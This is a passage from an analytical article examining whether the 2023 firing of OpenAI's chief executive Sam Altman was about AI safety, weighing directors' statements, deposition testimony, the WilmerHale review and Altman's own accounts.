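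Toner gave four examples. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He had not disclosed that he owned the startup fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. After Toner co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, he had lied to other directors to try to get her removed. He had also given the board inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

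The last of these is distrust over safety procedures, the third of the four kinds of safety disagreement, and it is hard to reconcile with an unqualified statement that the firing was not about AI safety. Toner could reply that the objection was to being misled, and that she would have objected just as much if Altman had misled the board about money, as she thought he had about the fund. But in this example the candor explanation and the safety explanation describe the same fault.

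The other three have weaker links to safety. People at OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview", and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022, so Altman may not have thought the release needed board approval. If so, the example is better evidence that the directors knew little about the company than that they missed a danger. The paper was about safety, but Toner complained about the lying that followed it. She thought the press had made far too much of the episode. The directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when it happened, so it can't have started those discussions.

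McCauley had said even less than Toner when they left the board, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* noted. Her first substantial statement was an *Economist* article she wrote with Toner, published on 26 May, two days before the podcast. They wrote that Altman's long-standing behavior had, among other things, undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They thus tied the loss of trust to safety, but did not say that they had disagreed with Altman about whether any model was safe.

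By May 2024 Toner and McCauley had a reason to emphasize safety, whereas in December 2023 Toner had had a reason to play it down. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) described their article as an argument that governments must regulate AI companies because OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" had not been enough. Hetzner quotes the article's conclusion that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". A failure of safety oversight supports that conclusion much better than a quarrel about who owned a fund. According to Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November*, OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, answered the podcast by citing the WilmerHale review's finding that product safety was not the reason for the firing.

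### The depositions

Toner and McCauley gave depositions in 2025 for *Musk v. Altman*. The court released parts of them in January 2026, and the jury watched video extracts on 6 and 7 May. Toner testified that the directors had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", and that there was "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that the pattern "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Field reports that she also spoke of management problems and of his "manipulation" of board processes. She did not mention safety in these summary descriptions or in her resignation post.

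Elsewhere in her evidence, she said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. She also described the methods of OpenAI's safety board as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) records both remarks. The remarks show that she had doubts about the company's safety work itself, apart from what Altman said about it. But she also thought the work was improving, and nothing in the reports suggests that she gave its quality as a reason for firing him.

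In the published extracts and courtroom reports, no lawyer directly asks Toner or McCauley whether safety was the reason for the firing. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes the closest exchange, in which a lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents, one at a time, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision.

| What the lawyer put to McCauley | Was it a matter of candor? | Did it concern safety? |
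|---|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | No, it was a dispute over who should join the board | Yes |
| He said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| He did not disclose that a GPT-4 test in India had gone ahead without safety board review | Yes | Yes |
| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | Yes | Loosely |
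| He falsely said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Yes | No, though the quarrel followed Toner's paper on safety |
| He falsely said the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety board review | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six incidents concern safety reviews or a safety expert. This is the best evidence against the claim that safety had nothing to do with the firing, because it is sworn testimony from a director who voted to fire Altman. It is a limited measure of how much safety mattered, though, because the lawyer chose the incidents and the wording, and McCauley mostly answered "yes". The list also leaves out the startup fund, which a reporter's live summary of the testimony about the firing gave as the primary reason (Field and Lopatto, 2026). A lawyer who wanted to show that the board cared about conflicts of interest could have chosen incidents that hardly involved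 safety.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives details of two of the three similar incidents about reviews. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft ran the test in India without the committee's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors about it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called the Indian deployment one of the "red flags" that led to the firing. On GPT-4 Turbo, McCauley said directors had seen screenshots, so they were relying on someone else's evidence for that incident.

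No director has claimed that the model was dangerous in any of these cases. The complaint was that Altman had misreported or concealed whether a review had taken place. That complaint would still apply if every model had turned out to be harmless, a point that David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert, made to the jury about GPT-4 Turbo. The depositions are therefore consistent with denials of a dispute over whether a particular product was safe to release, but they contradict denials that cover safety processes.

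The directors and Altman did disagree about adding a safety expert to the board. Before the firing, the board had considered several specialists in AI risk, including Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet, contributed "significantly" to a deadlock over any proposal to add one, and generally proposed candidates with "more of a commercial startup background". A person can lie about a safety review without holding any particular opinion about safety, but it is hard to describe a year of argument over whether the next director should know about AI risk or about startups without mentioning safety. But McCauley gave this dispute a smaller role than the lawyer's question implied. She said that the failure to add independent directors and a safety specialist "exacerbated our concerns", which suggests that the concerns already existed.

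McCauley herself talked mostly about honesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she listed "buckets of concerns", which were resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior leaders. She described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. She also said that doubts had been growing about the nonprofit board's oversight of the business when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". This comes close to a safety disagreement in the broadest sense, because it gives the coming power of AI as a reason weak oversight mattered. But the reporter added the bracketed words. McCauley probably did mean AI, given what OpenAI makes, but she may not have said "safety".

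OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on how the board had carried out the firing. Toner acknowledged under questioning that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Asked about talks during the crisis on merging with Anthropic, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks are poor evidence of why the directors had fired Altman on the Friday, even though the choice of partner might suggest a preference for a more cautious company. By the time of the talks, the directors were trying to save an organization whose staff were about to leave.

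### Whether the account changed

Toner's central claim has hardly changed. The directors' memo, her resignation post, the podcast and her deposition all say that the board could not supervise Altman, and from the podcast onward she attributed this to what he hid or misstated. She has never withdrawn her denial that the firing was meant to slow OpenAI down. The directors had already outlined the complaint about supervision when they announced the firing, so she did not invent it after losing her seat. People who worried about safety had been making similar complaints for years. According to Hao, some of the researchers under Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought that the 2019 deal had given Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had described to them.

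The directors' account of safety's role did change. In December 2023 Toner contrasted trust with AI safety. Five months later she said Altman had given false information about safety processes, and used this as one of her main examples of why the board had lost trust in him. McCauley's deposition added more incidents of the same type. Toner may have been giving details of a fault she had first described in general terms, or her emphasis may have shifted when her interests did. Hetzner raised the possibility that her remarks were "sour grapes", though he thought that other people's criticism of Altman made this harder to maintain.

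Both readings have some merit, but the change of emphasis doesn't make the incidents doubtful. McCauley confirmed them under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to produce a record of the missing approvals if one existed. The December denial does need revising. It is true if "AI safety" meant a dispute over how dangerous OpenAI's models were or how fast the company should move, which is how most people were using the phrase that month, but not if the denial meant that safety played no part in the loss of trust.

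### D'Angelo

D'Angelo's silence matters because his vote was the hardest to explain as the result of a disagreement over safety. Most of what is known about his reasons comes from Toner, and in her account he had several that have little to do with the dangers of AI.

Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more engaged director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, "because the technology seemed to be advancing". In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should perhaps step down. This surprised Toner because the directors had agreed that a conflict became unacceptable when someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's, and D'Angelo's product, Poe, only used models made by others. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that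 having a customer on the board was causing communication difficulties inside the company. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about those difficulties first. Toner later found that Altman had never tried to resolve them, and had either not spoken to D'Angelo at all or complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove a director who was supervising them more actively.

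D'Angelo also started the inquiry into the startup fund. Other founders and investors had asked him about it at a dinner, and he emailed the board to understand how it worked. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the $175 million fund. Altman said he didn't benefit from it, but Toner objected that he had served as a supposedly independent director without disclosing his ownership.

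So D'Angelo had reasons to distrust Altman that came from his own experience and didn't depend on his views about AGI. This makes his vote much easier to explain under the candor explanation than under any version of the safety theory. Toner's remark about the advancing technology qualifies this slightly, since it suggests that D'Angelo supervised the company more closely because of what it was building. He also signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Altman signed it too, so it doesn't distinguish the two sides.

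D'Angelo's conduct during the crisis is consistent with his thinking that the board could settle the dispute. On the Sunday night, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently one that would allow Altman to return. D'Angelo also stayed on the board when Altman returned. A director who believed that Altman was too dangerous to control AGI would have found this hard to accept, unless he thought that one skeptical director was better than none.

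Staying on the board also gave D'Angelo reasons to keep quiet. A sitting director can't easily tell the public that his chief executive lied to him, and D'Angelo ran a company that sold access to OpenAI's models. People would have asked why he remained if he had endorsed the safety theory, and he might have had to explain why the board fired Altman if he had publicly rejected it. Toner has said that "all four of us" stopped believing Altman. D'Angelo does not appear to have contradicted her, but he has commented so little on the firing that this is only weak confirmation.

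## The WilmerHale review and the new board's statements

D'Angelo was one of three directors on the new board when it ordered an inquiry into the firing. A special committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI published the committee's summary of the firm's findings on 8 March 2024. In the most formal of the denials, the committee wrote that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development, and that it resulted from a loss of trust between him and the prior board.

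### How the lawyers worked

Taylor and Summers chaired the committee. Neither had taken part in the firing, so their denial is second-hand, like Lightcap's and Shear's, but it was based on far more investigation. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, company executives and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers examined the management and governance complaints that had reached the prior board, along with other issues they found. They also "evaluated various corporate actions", which the committee didn't name.

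The most important witnesses were the four directors who had voted to fire Altman. Sutskever later testified that WilmerHale interviewed him, and Taylor and Summers wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given "ample input". The committee also thanked current and former directors for their cooperation, presumably including D'Angelo. The lawyers probably heard from all four, and could compare their accounts with messages written at the time. This gives the review a better factual basis than any other second-hand denial. Shear, for example, had only a few hours of conversations to go on.

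The committee chose the published wording, so readers have the directors' reasons as the lawyers understood them and as the committee then described them. A small change of emphasis at either step could affect whether a complaint appears to be about safety or about honesty.

OpenAI released the summary alongside the announcement that Altman was rejoining the board with three new directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional committees, including one for mission and strategy. These changes give some idea of what the board thought needed fixing. The conflict-of-interest policy, for instance, fits the prior board's complaint about the startup fund. None of the changes OpenAI listed dealt specifically with how it reviewed models before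 release, or with what the chief executive had to tell directors about those reviews. That fits the finding, but it could also mean that the committee paid little attention to the subject.

### What the finding rules out

The finding that "product safety" concerns did not cause the firing clearly rules out a dispute over whether a particular model was safe to release. This part of the finding is easy to believe because neither Toner nor McCauley has since described such a dispute, even when they had good reason to.

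The finding also explicitly rules out a dispute over the pace of development as the cause. Toner had already denied this in her resignation post, and the two denials aren't fully independent because the lawyers interviewed her. But the lawyers also reviewed documents. If directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down, they would probably have said so in messages to one another, and WilmerHale would have had a good chance of finding those messages.

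Distrust over safety procedures is much harder to classify, because a false statement about a safety review can count as either a product safety concern or a loss of trust. The committee didn't explain how it distinguished the two. McCauley later agreed under oath that three incidents involving safety reviews had contributed to the decision. Her testimony is compatible with the finding only if the committee counted those incidents as matters of trust.

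Toner's deposition raises the same difficulty because her complaint concerned both candor and product safety. Local News Matters (2026) reported her testimony that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. If Toner told WilmerHale something similar in the winter of 2023–24, someone had to decide whether to classify it as a matter of trust or of safety. Calling it a loss of trust was defensible, since Toner herself had called it that in December, but a reader of the summary would not have guessed that safety reviews were involved.

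In the rest of the sentence, the committee ruled out only concerns about OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It did not rule out concerns about statements to the board, which were the directors' original complaint. After Toner's podcast interview, commenters on an online forum pointed out that she had not alleged any of the things on the committee's list.

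The committee did not address whether the directors doubted that Altman should control AGI. "Loss of trust" is compatible with such a doubt, as it is with almost any other reason for firing someone. The finding that the prior board had believed firing Altman would "mitigate internal management challenges" is weak evidence against it, because this sounds like a board dealing with a difficult manager rather than one trying to keep a dangerous technology out of his hands. But Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that people close to Altman had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to lead the development of transformative technology, as well as to run the company. It is unknown whether WilmerHale asked the four directors about such doubts.

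### The 17 November statement and "did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The only rationale in it was Altman's lack of candor, so the lawyers accepted that this was the directors' real reason. This is evidence against the theory that "not consistently candid" was a polite cover for alarm about Q* or some other breakthrough, since the lawyers had the witnesses and documents to uncover such a deception.

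However, the conclusion is about what the directors believed, and they could have been sincere and still misjudged Altman. The committee did not say in its summary whether he had misled the board. But according to one headline at the time, the inquiry had cleared him.

The committee accepted the announcement as accurate, and so accepted its claim that Altman's lack of candor had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. Those responsibilities were to OpenAI's mission, which was largely about building AGI safely. The finding therefore can't have been meant to rule out any connection between the firing and safety, though this doesn't make the firing a safety dispute.

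The committee said the prior board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". With the second phrase, the lawyers were addressing what the board had to do. Directors are rarely obliged to fire anyone, and conduct can be bad enough to justify a dismissal without being so bad that no reasonable board could have kept the person on. The lawyers' answer would have been the same if Altman had told a few trivial untruths or, quite possibly, several serious ones. Two commenters on the forum read too much into the phrase. One took it as a sign that the lawyers had found no lies, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal. The other thought it was an insult, since one would hope for more than that from a chief executive.

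The summary criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable and without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The lawyers also found that the directors hadn't expected the firing to destabilize the company. These findings don't bear directly on motive, although directors who believed they were averting a catastrophe would have had more reason to expect opposition and prepare for it.

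### The reply in *The Economist*

Taylor and Summers cited the review on 30 May 2024, when they replied in *The Economist* to an article Toner and McCauley had published there four days earlier. They wrote that the review's findings had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern necessitated Mr Altman's replacement". They introduced the finding about product safety and pace with "In fact", as if it made the same point more precisely.

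The March finding is about what led the directors to act, while the May claim is about how serious the safety concerns were and whether they left the board any choice. Suppose a hospital fires a manager for filing a safety report late, when a warning would have been enough. A safety concern led to the firing but didn't make it necessary. Now suppose a restaurant fires a cook for theft and learns a week later that he had been serving spoiled meat. The spoiled meat would have made it necessary to fire him, but it played no part in the restaurant's decision.

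The two claims also differ in scope. In March the committee flatly denied that concerns about product safety played any part, but its denial covered only those concerns. Taylor and Summers made a weaker denial in May about "any kind of AI safety concern", a phrase that includes all four meanings of a safety disagreement. Anyone who reads the two together quickly is likely to conclude that no kind of safety concern played any part, though neither the committee nor Taylor and Summers said that.

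Taylor and Summers may not have intended this. "Necessitated" is close in meaning to "mandate", so they may have conflated two of the March findings. There is also a reasonable argument from one claim to the other. At least two of the four directors who fired Altman were deeply worried about advanced AI. If they had known of a danger that made it necessary to replace him, they would surely have acted because of it, so the finding that they acted for another reason suggests that they knew of no such danger. This argument is strong for an imminent catastrophe or a model that should never have been released, but weak for misreported safety reviews, which could have helped persuade the directors without forcing them to act.

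Taylor and Summers also rejected a somewhat different claim from the one Toner and McCauley had made. According to Kachwala's Reuters report, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, the two former directors had defended the firing by arguing that directors had to oversee the company independently and guard its "public-interest mission". They had complained that Altman undermined this oversight, including oversight of safety protocols, but had not written that a safety concern left them no alternative. Kachwala's report nonetheless opened by attributing to them the claim that safety concerns "necessitated" the firing. The main disagreement was over whether Altman had been honest with his board, but this framing made it look like a dispute over whether safety was the cause.

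Taylor and Summers relied mostly on their own experience to defend Altman's honesty. They wrote that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI, but the only incident they discussed in any detail was the release of ChatGPT. They added that they had dealt with Altman almost every day for six months and considered him "highly forthcoming" and a good colleague to the other managers. This is poor evidence of how he behaved before November 2023, because a chief executive fired by one board for a lack of candor has a strong reason to be candid with the next. Their description of those six months is also open to challenge. According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati, who was still on the management team during that period, later testified that her problems with Altman had persisted after his return and that he told people what they wanted to hear.

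### No written report

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that WilmerHale had delivered its findings only in oral briefings and had never produced a written report. Without one, nobody outside the inquiry can compare the committee's wording with the lawyers' own. Tech Brew, a trade newsletter, repeated that there was no written report in its account of the article.

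Many people had assumed that a full report existed and that OpenAI was keeping it private. Shortly before the summary came out, one forum commenter put an 85% chance on the full report staying unpublished, without raising the possibility that there was none. The committee had not said that one existed. It had written about "findings" and mentioned that WilmerHale briefed it several times. But a document titled as a summary suggests a longer one, and the committee did not correct that impression. OpenAI does not appear to have released any more of the underlying findings since then, even after *Musk v. Altman* made much other evidence about the firing public.

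No written report commits the lawyers to particular words, so the only fixed text is the one their client wrote. If a WilmerHale lawyer had told the committee that the directors were not worried about any particular product, but were worried that Altman was misinforming them about safety reviews, the committee could have turned this into the published sentence without writing anything false, and no document would show what it had left out. There is no evidence that this happened, but without a written report it can't be ruled out, and the finding is most doubtful in how it describes those incidents.

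There are innocent reasons to avoid a written report. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand documents, and Musk had begun legal action against OpenAI by the time the committee finished. One director thought no written report was needed. That is reasonable for the board's own purposes, because directors could listen to their lawyers and question them before deciding whether to keep Altman. It is less convincing as an answer to the public, whom OpenAI was asking to accept the conclusion without seeing the reasoning.

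### Complaints about the design, and the replies

The New Yorker also reported that people close to the inquiry complained about its design, while the lawyers defended their work as independent and careful. Similar complaints had circulated online in March 2024. The commenter who had predicted that the report would stay private wrote that they had heard investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality and were looking only at the firing. These were rumors from an unnamed source, and the one about scope conflicts with the committee's statement that the lawyers pursued additional issues of their own. The commenter also noted that the board created an anonymous reporting line only after the inquiry ended.

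If the rumor about confidentiality was true, the review had a serious weakness. Altman had been back in charge since November, so an employee with a complaint about him would have been giving evidence against the boss, and WilmerHale might have heard too little about whether he deserved to be fired. This matters much less for why the directors fired him, because Toner and McCauley had already left OpenAI and had no jobs there to protect. Similarly, a review confined to the firing could establish the four directors' motives, even though it would be a poor investigation of Altman's career.

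Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023 who left before the firing, criticized the inquiry under oath. On 6 May 2026 she told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that the crisis had worried her for several reasons, including Microsoft's power over OpenAI and the removal of directors who had voted against Altman. Robertson and colleagues reported her as saying, in substance, that she was concerned "more than anything else" that the firm OpenAI hired to investigate had not told the public what really happened.

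Zilis was in no position to know what the lawyers had found. After the firing, she texted Altman her support and told him she had "no idea what's going on". She was also not neutral, since she has four children with Musk and has worked for three of his companies, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pressed her on differences between her testimony and her earlier deposition, remarking that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". Her remaining criticism, that the public learned very little, can be established without her testimony.

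Zilis's testimony about her own time on the board is more useful, and it tends to support the review. She said that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to directors, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. She was also troubled by a proposed deal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. The two men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, but Local News Matters reported that she considered it a "major bet on a speculative technology". Her complaints, like many of Toner's, were about being kept informed and about conflicts of interest. She did not describe a fight over the dangers of a model, although she had strong ties to Musk and distrusted the inquiry.

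Sutskever gave the committee more support, but it was limited. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Eddy asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He answered "No", and then "Nothing to my knowledge". When she asked about the integrity of the investigation itself, he said that he had been "too removed from those procedures", and agreed that he couldn't judge it either way. He also didn't remember the law firm's name. Sutskever had led the effort to remove Altman, so he had no obvious wish to flatter the people who confirmed Altman's return, though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He said only that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence, and did not endorse their finding.

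### What the committee and the company stood to gain

Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back. Fortune wrote at the time that Altman had secured "a more favorable board." Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, so they were not simply Altman's choices. But OpenAI had rehired Altman on 21 November, before anyone had investigated, and the committee concluded by recommending that the board endorse that decision. If the lawyers had found that the directors fired him over the safety of OpenAI's technology, it would have meant that the company had put him back in charge of that technology without first looking into their concerns. A finding of broken trust was much easier for OpenAI to accept, because a new board could build its own working relationship with Altman.

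OpenAI had even more at stake. Each item on the committee's list would have reassured someone who could cause the company trouble. Customers cared about product safety and security. Investors cared about finances and about what the company had told them, which the US securities regulator was also examining by then. Local News Matters noted that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating OpenAI since before the firing. OpenAI had also recently completed a deal that valued it at $80 billion. A broken relationship between the chief executive and a board that had mostly departed threatened none of these interests. The list is close to the one in Lightcap's memo, which he wrote to calm the same kinds of people.

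These incentives are a reason to read the finding narrowly, but not a good reason to think it false. If the committee had only wanted to protect Altman, it could have left out its conclusions that the prior board's announcement was accurate and that the directors had acted within their discretion, neither of which helped him. Including them may have done him little harm and made the former directors less likely to protest. But the former directors could still contradict the finding in public, so a flatly false statement about their motives would have been a foolish risk. Toner later talked at length about Altman's honesty, and she still denied that a technological advance had frightened the board.

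D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was also on the board that Taylor said had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI. He knew why he had voted that way, and he let his colleagues publish the statement that neither product safety nor the pace of development had been the reason. His assent is weaker evidence than a statement of his own would be, given his reasons for keeping quiet, but unlike Taylor and Summers, he had taken part in the original decision.

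## Sam Altman's own accounts

Altman does not appear to have ever flatly denied that safety was the reason for his firing. He has discussed the firing in interviews, posts, an essay and a day of testimony. He has denied trying to deceive the directors and has often declined to say why they acted. OpenAI returned him to its board the day it published the WilmerHale findings, but he does not appear to have adopted the finding about product safety as his own denial.

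### The denial in the headline

BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him* describes an interview that Altman and Murati gave The Verge on 29 November 2023, the day he formally returned as chief executive. Altman gave no reason for the firing when The Verge asked, although the article's headline ends "But It Wasn't About AI Safety". He replied that there would be an independent review and that he was "looking forward to learning more". He also wouldn't say why the directors had lost trust in him.

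When The Verge asked whether OpenAI's approach to safety work would change, Murati, not Altman, replied that the events had nothing to do with safety. Given the question, she may mainly have meant that the approach wouldn't change. Altman had answered most of the other questions, but he added nothing to her reply. The Verge then asked about Q*, the rumored breakthrough, and he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak".

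### "Misunderstandings"

Altman also wrote to staff that day, and OpenAI published his message alongside one from the new chair, Taylor. Both men mentioned the coming review, but neither gave a reason for the firing. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort in reaching a settlement, praised Shear's "dedication to AI safety", and listed research and safety work first among three priorities. On X, Altman (2023) wrote that there had been "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board".

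Altman was still using the word "misunderstandings" under oath in 2026. It is a mild denial of dishonesty, because someone who has been misunderstood hasn't lied, but it leaves open what the misunderstandings were about. McCauley later testified that Altman had misreported or concealed the status of several safety reviews, and if those were misunderstandings, they concerned safety.

The same posts help in judging how far to rely on Altman's public statements from that week. He defended D'Angelo against talk of a conflict of interest, writing that D'Angelo had "always been very clear" about it and that OpenAI had "found it helpful to have customer representation on our Board". But according to Toner, Altman had cited that conflict in an April email to the board as a reason D'Angelo should perhaps step down. The two statements are compatible, since a director can be open about a conflict that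 is still too large, but the posts gave no hint that Altman had raised the idea. Altman was trying to calm things down and was willing to leave out old quarrels to do it, so his failure to mention a safety dispute that week is no evidence that there wasn't one.

Bajekal (2023), in *CEO of the Year 2023*, a profile for TIME, reported that the board had denied any dispute about product safety, selling the technology or the pace of research. Altman could also have given a denial by agreeing with the board, but the profile does not quote him saying anything similar, although he gave TIME three interviews, the last of them after his return. He described the call in which Sutskever fired him as feeling like "a weird dream". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company couldn't disclose details until the review was complete, which is probably the main reason Altman said so little at this stage.

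### Stress and anxiety

In December Altman came closer to suggesting a cause. *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a podcast released on the 7th, in which he recalled writing a note to himself about how to behave when other people "blame me like I'm blaming the board right now". *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod* (Pringle, 2023) reports that four days later he told an audience in Atlanta that people were anxious about AI and needed "a person to project it onto". He was talking about his treatment in the news and about people in general, not about the directors.

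The next day, at an event in New York, Altman did talk about the firing. He said that "everybody involved in this" gets "more stressed and more anxious" as superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) gets closer. TIME's *Sam Altman on OpenAI, Future Risks and Rewards, and Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) presented this as his explanation for the firing. If so, it is the closest he has come to naming a cause, and it is almost the opposite of a denial, because it attributes the decision to people's anxiety about the technology OpenAI was building. "Everybody" presumably included Altman, so he wasn't quite accusing the directors of panic. He also said that OpenAI had never wanted a small group to control AGI and had "clearly" got that wrong.

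He then tried to drop the subject. In January 2024 he told Bill Gates that the episode had been "a real moment of growing up" for OpenAI (Jackson, *Sam Altman calls brief ouster 'a real moment of growing up'*). At Davos that month he said he had been "super confused, super caught off-guard", and when the questions continued he asked whether the interviewer really wanted to spend the audience's time on "the soap opera" (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*).

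His longest account came in March 2024, on Lex Fridman's podcast. By then the reason he had given The Verge for not answering no longer applied, since he mentioned that OpenAI had already added new directors, which it did on the day it published the review's findings. In about 20 minutes on the firing, he still didn't say what the directors had held against him, and he didn't cite the finding that product safety wasn't the cause. In Fridman's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he calls the directors "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made "suboptimal decisions" under stress and time pressure. This is a kinder version of what he had said in New York, without the reference to superintelligence.

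Fridman asked Altman what Sutskever had seen, a reference to the joke that Sutskever had glimpsed AGI in the lab and been frightened. Altman answered, "None of us have seen AGI." He and Toner therefore agree that no secret breakthrough caused the firing, and since they agree on little else about it, that point can be treated as settled. But Altman also praised Sutskever for taking safety concerns "very seriously", and he declined to speak for him.

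He also told Fridman that the board had shrunk from nine members to six, "and then we couldn't agree on who to add". Toner said the deadlock was partly over appointing a safety specialist, which Altman didn't mention. He may have thought the argument was about experience, since he complained that the old board had few experienced directors. The deadlock was the only long-running disagreement with the directors that he acknowledged.

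In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman called the whole event a failure of governance. Toner and McCauley could have said the same, because they complained that the board could not govern Altman. He had earlier told Fridman that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He did not explain in either statement why the directors wanted to fire him. Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says Airbnb’s CEO and a ‘legendary’ VC saved OpenAI*, reported that Altman credited two friends with stopping him "from making several mistakes" after the firing. That is an admission about how he handled the crisis, not about what led to it.

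### The testimony of 12 May 2026

Altman gave his first account under oath to a jury on 12 May 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him about the call in which the directors fired him. Altman said they told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why. He said he was shocked and warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it," he told them. They answered that it was too late to stop. He described the hours that followed as a "fog of war". Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge reported the testimony from the courtroom.

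Altman then called the firing an "incredible betrayal". His answer closest to the subject of safety was "I was not trying to deceive the board"; he added that his only aim had been to "make safe AI" and share it with the world. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) has the fullest wording of this answer. He also said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as adding "a breakdown of trust", which is close to the special committee's wording.

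In the first part of that answer, Altman denies under oath that he intended to deceive. He knows his own intentions best, but he also has the most reason to misstate them. The denial doesn't settle whether what he told the directors was true, because a person can carelessly give a board false information. The second part is about his aims, not the directors' reasons. A director could have agreed that Altman wanted to make safe AI and still thought he was going about it badly, or that nobody could check whether he was.

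Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," as Ruwitch reported. He accepted that business associates had called him a liar ("I have heard people say that") but rejected the description. Molo went through a list of critics, including Sutskever, Murati and two founders of Anthropic. Altman said he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

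Altman answered one of the directors' examples in more detail. He said he had held the OpenAI Startup Fund temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. He said he never received money from it. That reasonably answers a charge of profiteering, but Toner's complaint was that he hadn't told the board he owned the fund. Reports of the testimony don't include a comparable explanation of the safety reviews.

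When Molo kept returning to the phrase "consistently candid", Altman said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and then, "they asked me to come back the next morning" (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). No other insider has cast doubt on the candor explanation under oath in quite this way, and people who believe the safety theory could cite the remark. But Altman didn't say what he thought the rest of the reason was, and a personal grievance or a struggle for control would fit his words as well as fear of AI would.

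The evidence he offered for his doubts is also weak. He seems to have meant that directors who thought him dishonest would not have wanted him back within a day. But people close to the board told TIME that the Saturday call was an attempt to find ways to stabilize the company before it collapsed. Altman partly supported this account when he told Fridman that two directors had called to say they "didn't mean to destabilize things" and to ask whether they could talk about his return. A board can believe that its chief executive misled it and still consider taking him back to avoid losing nearly the whole staff.

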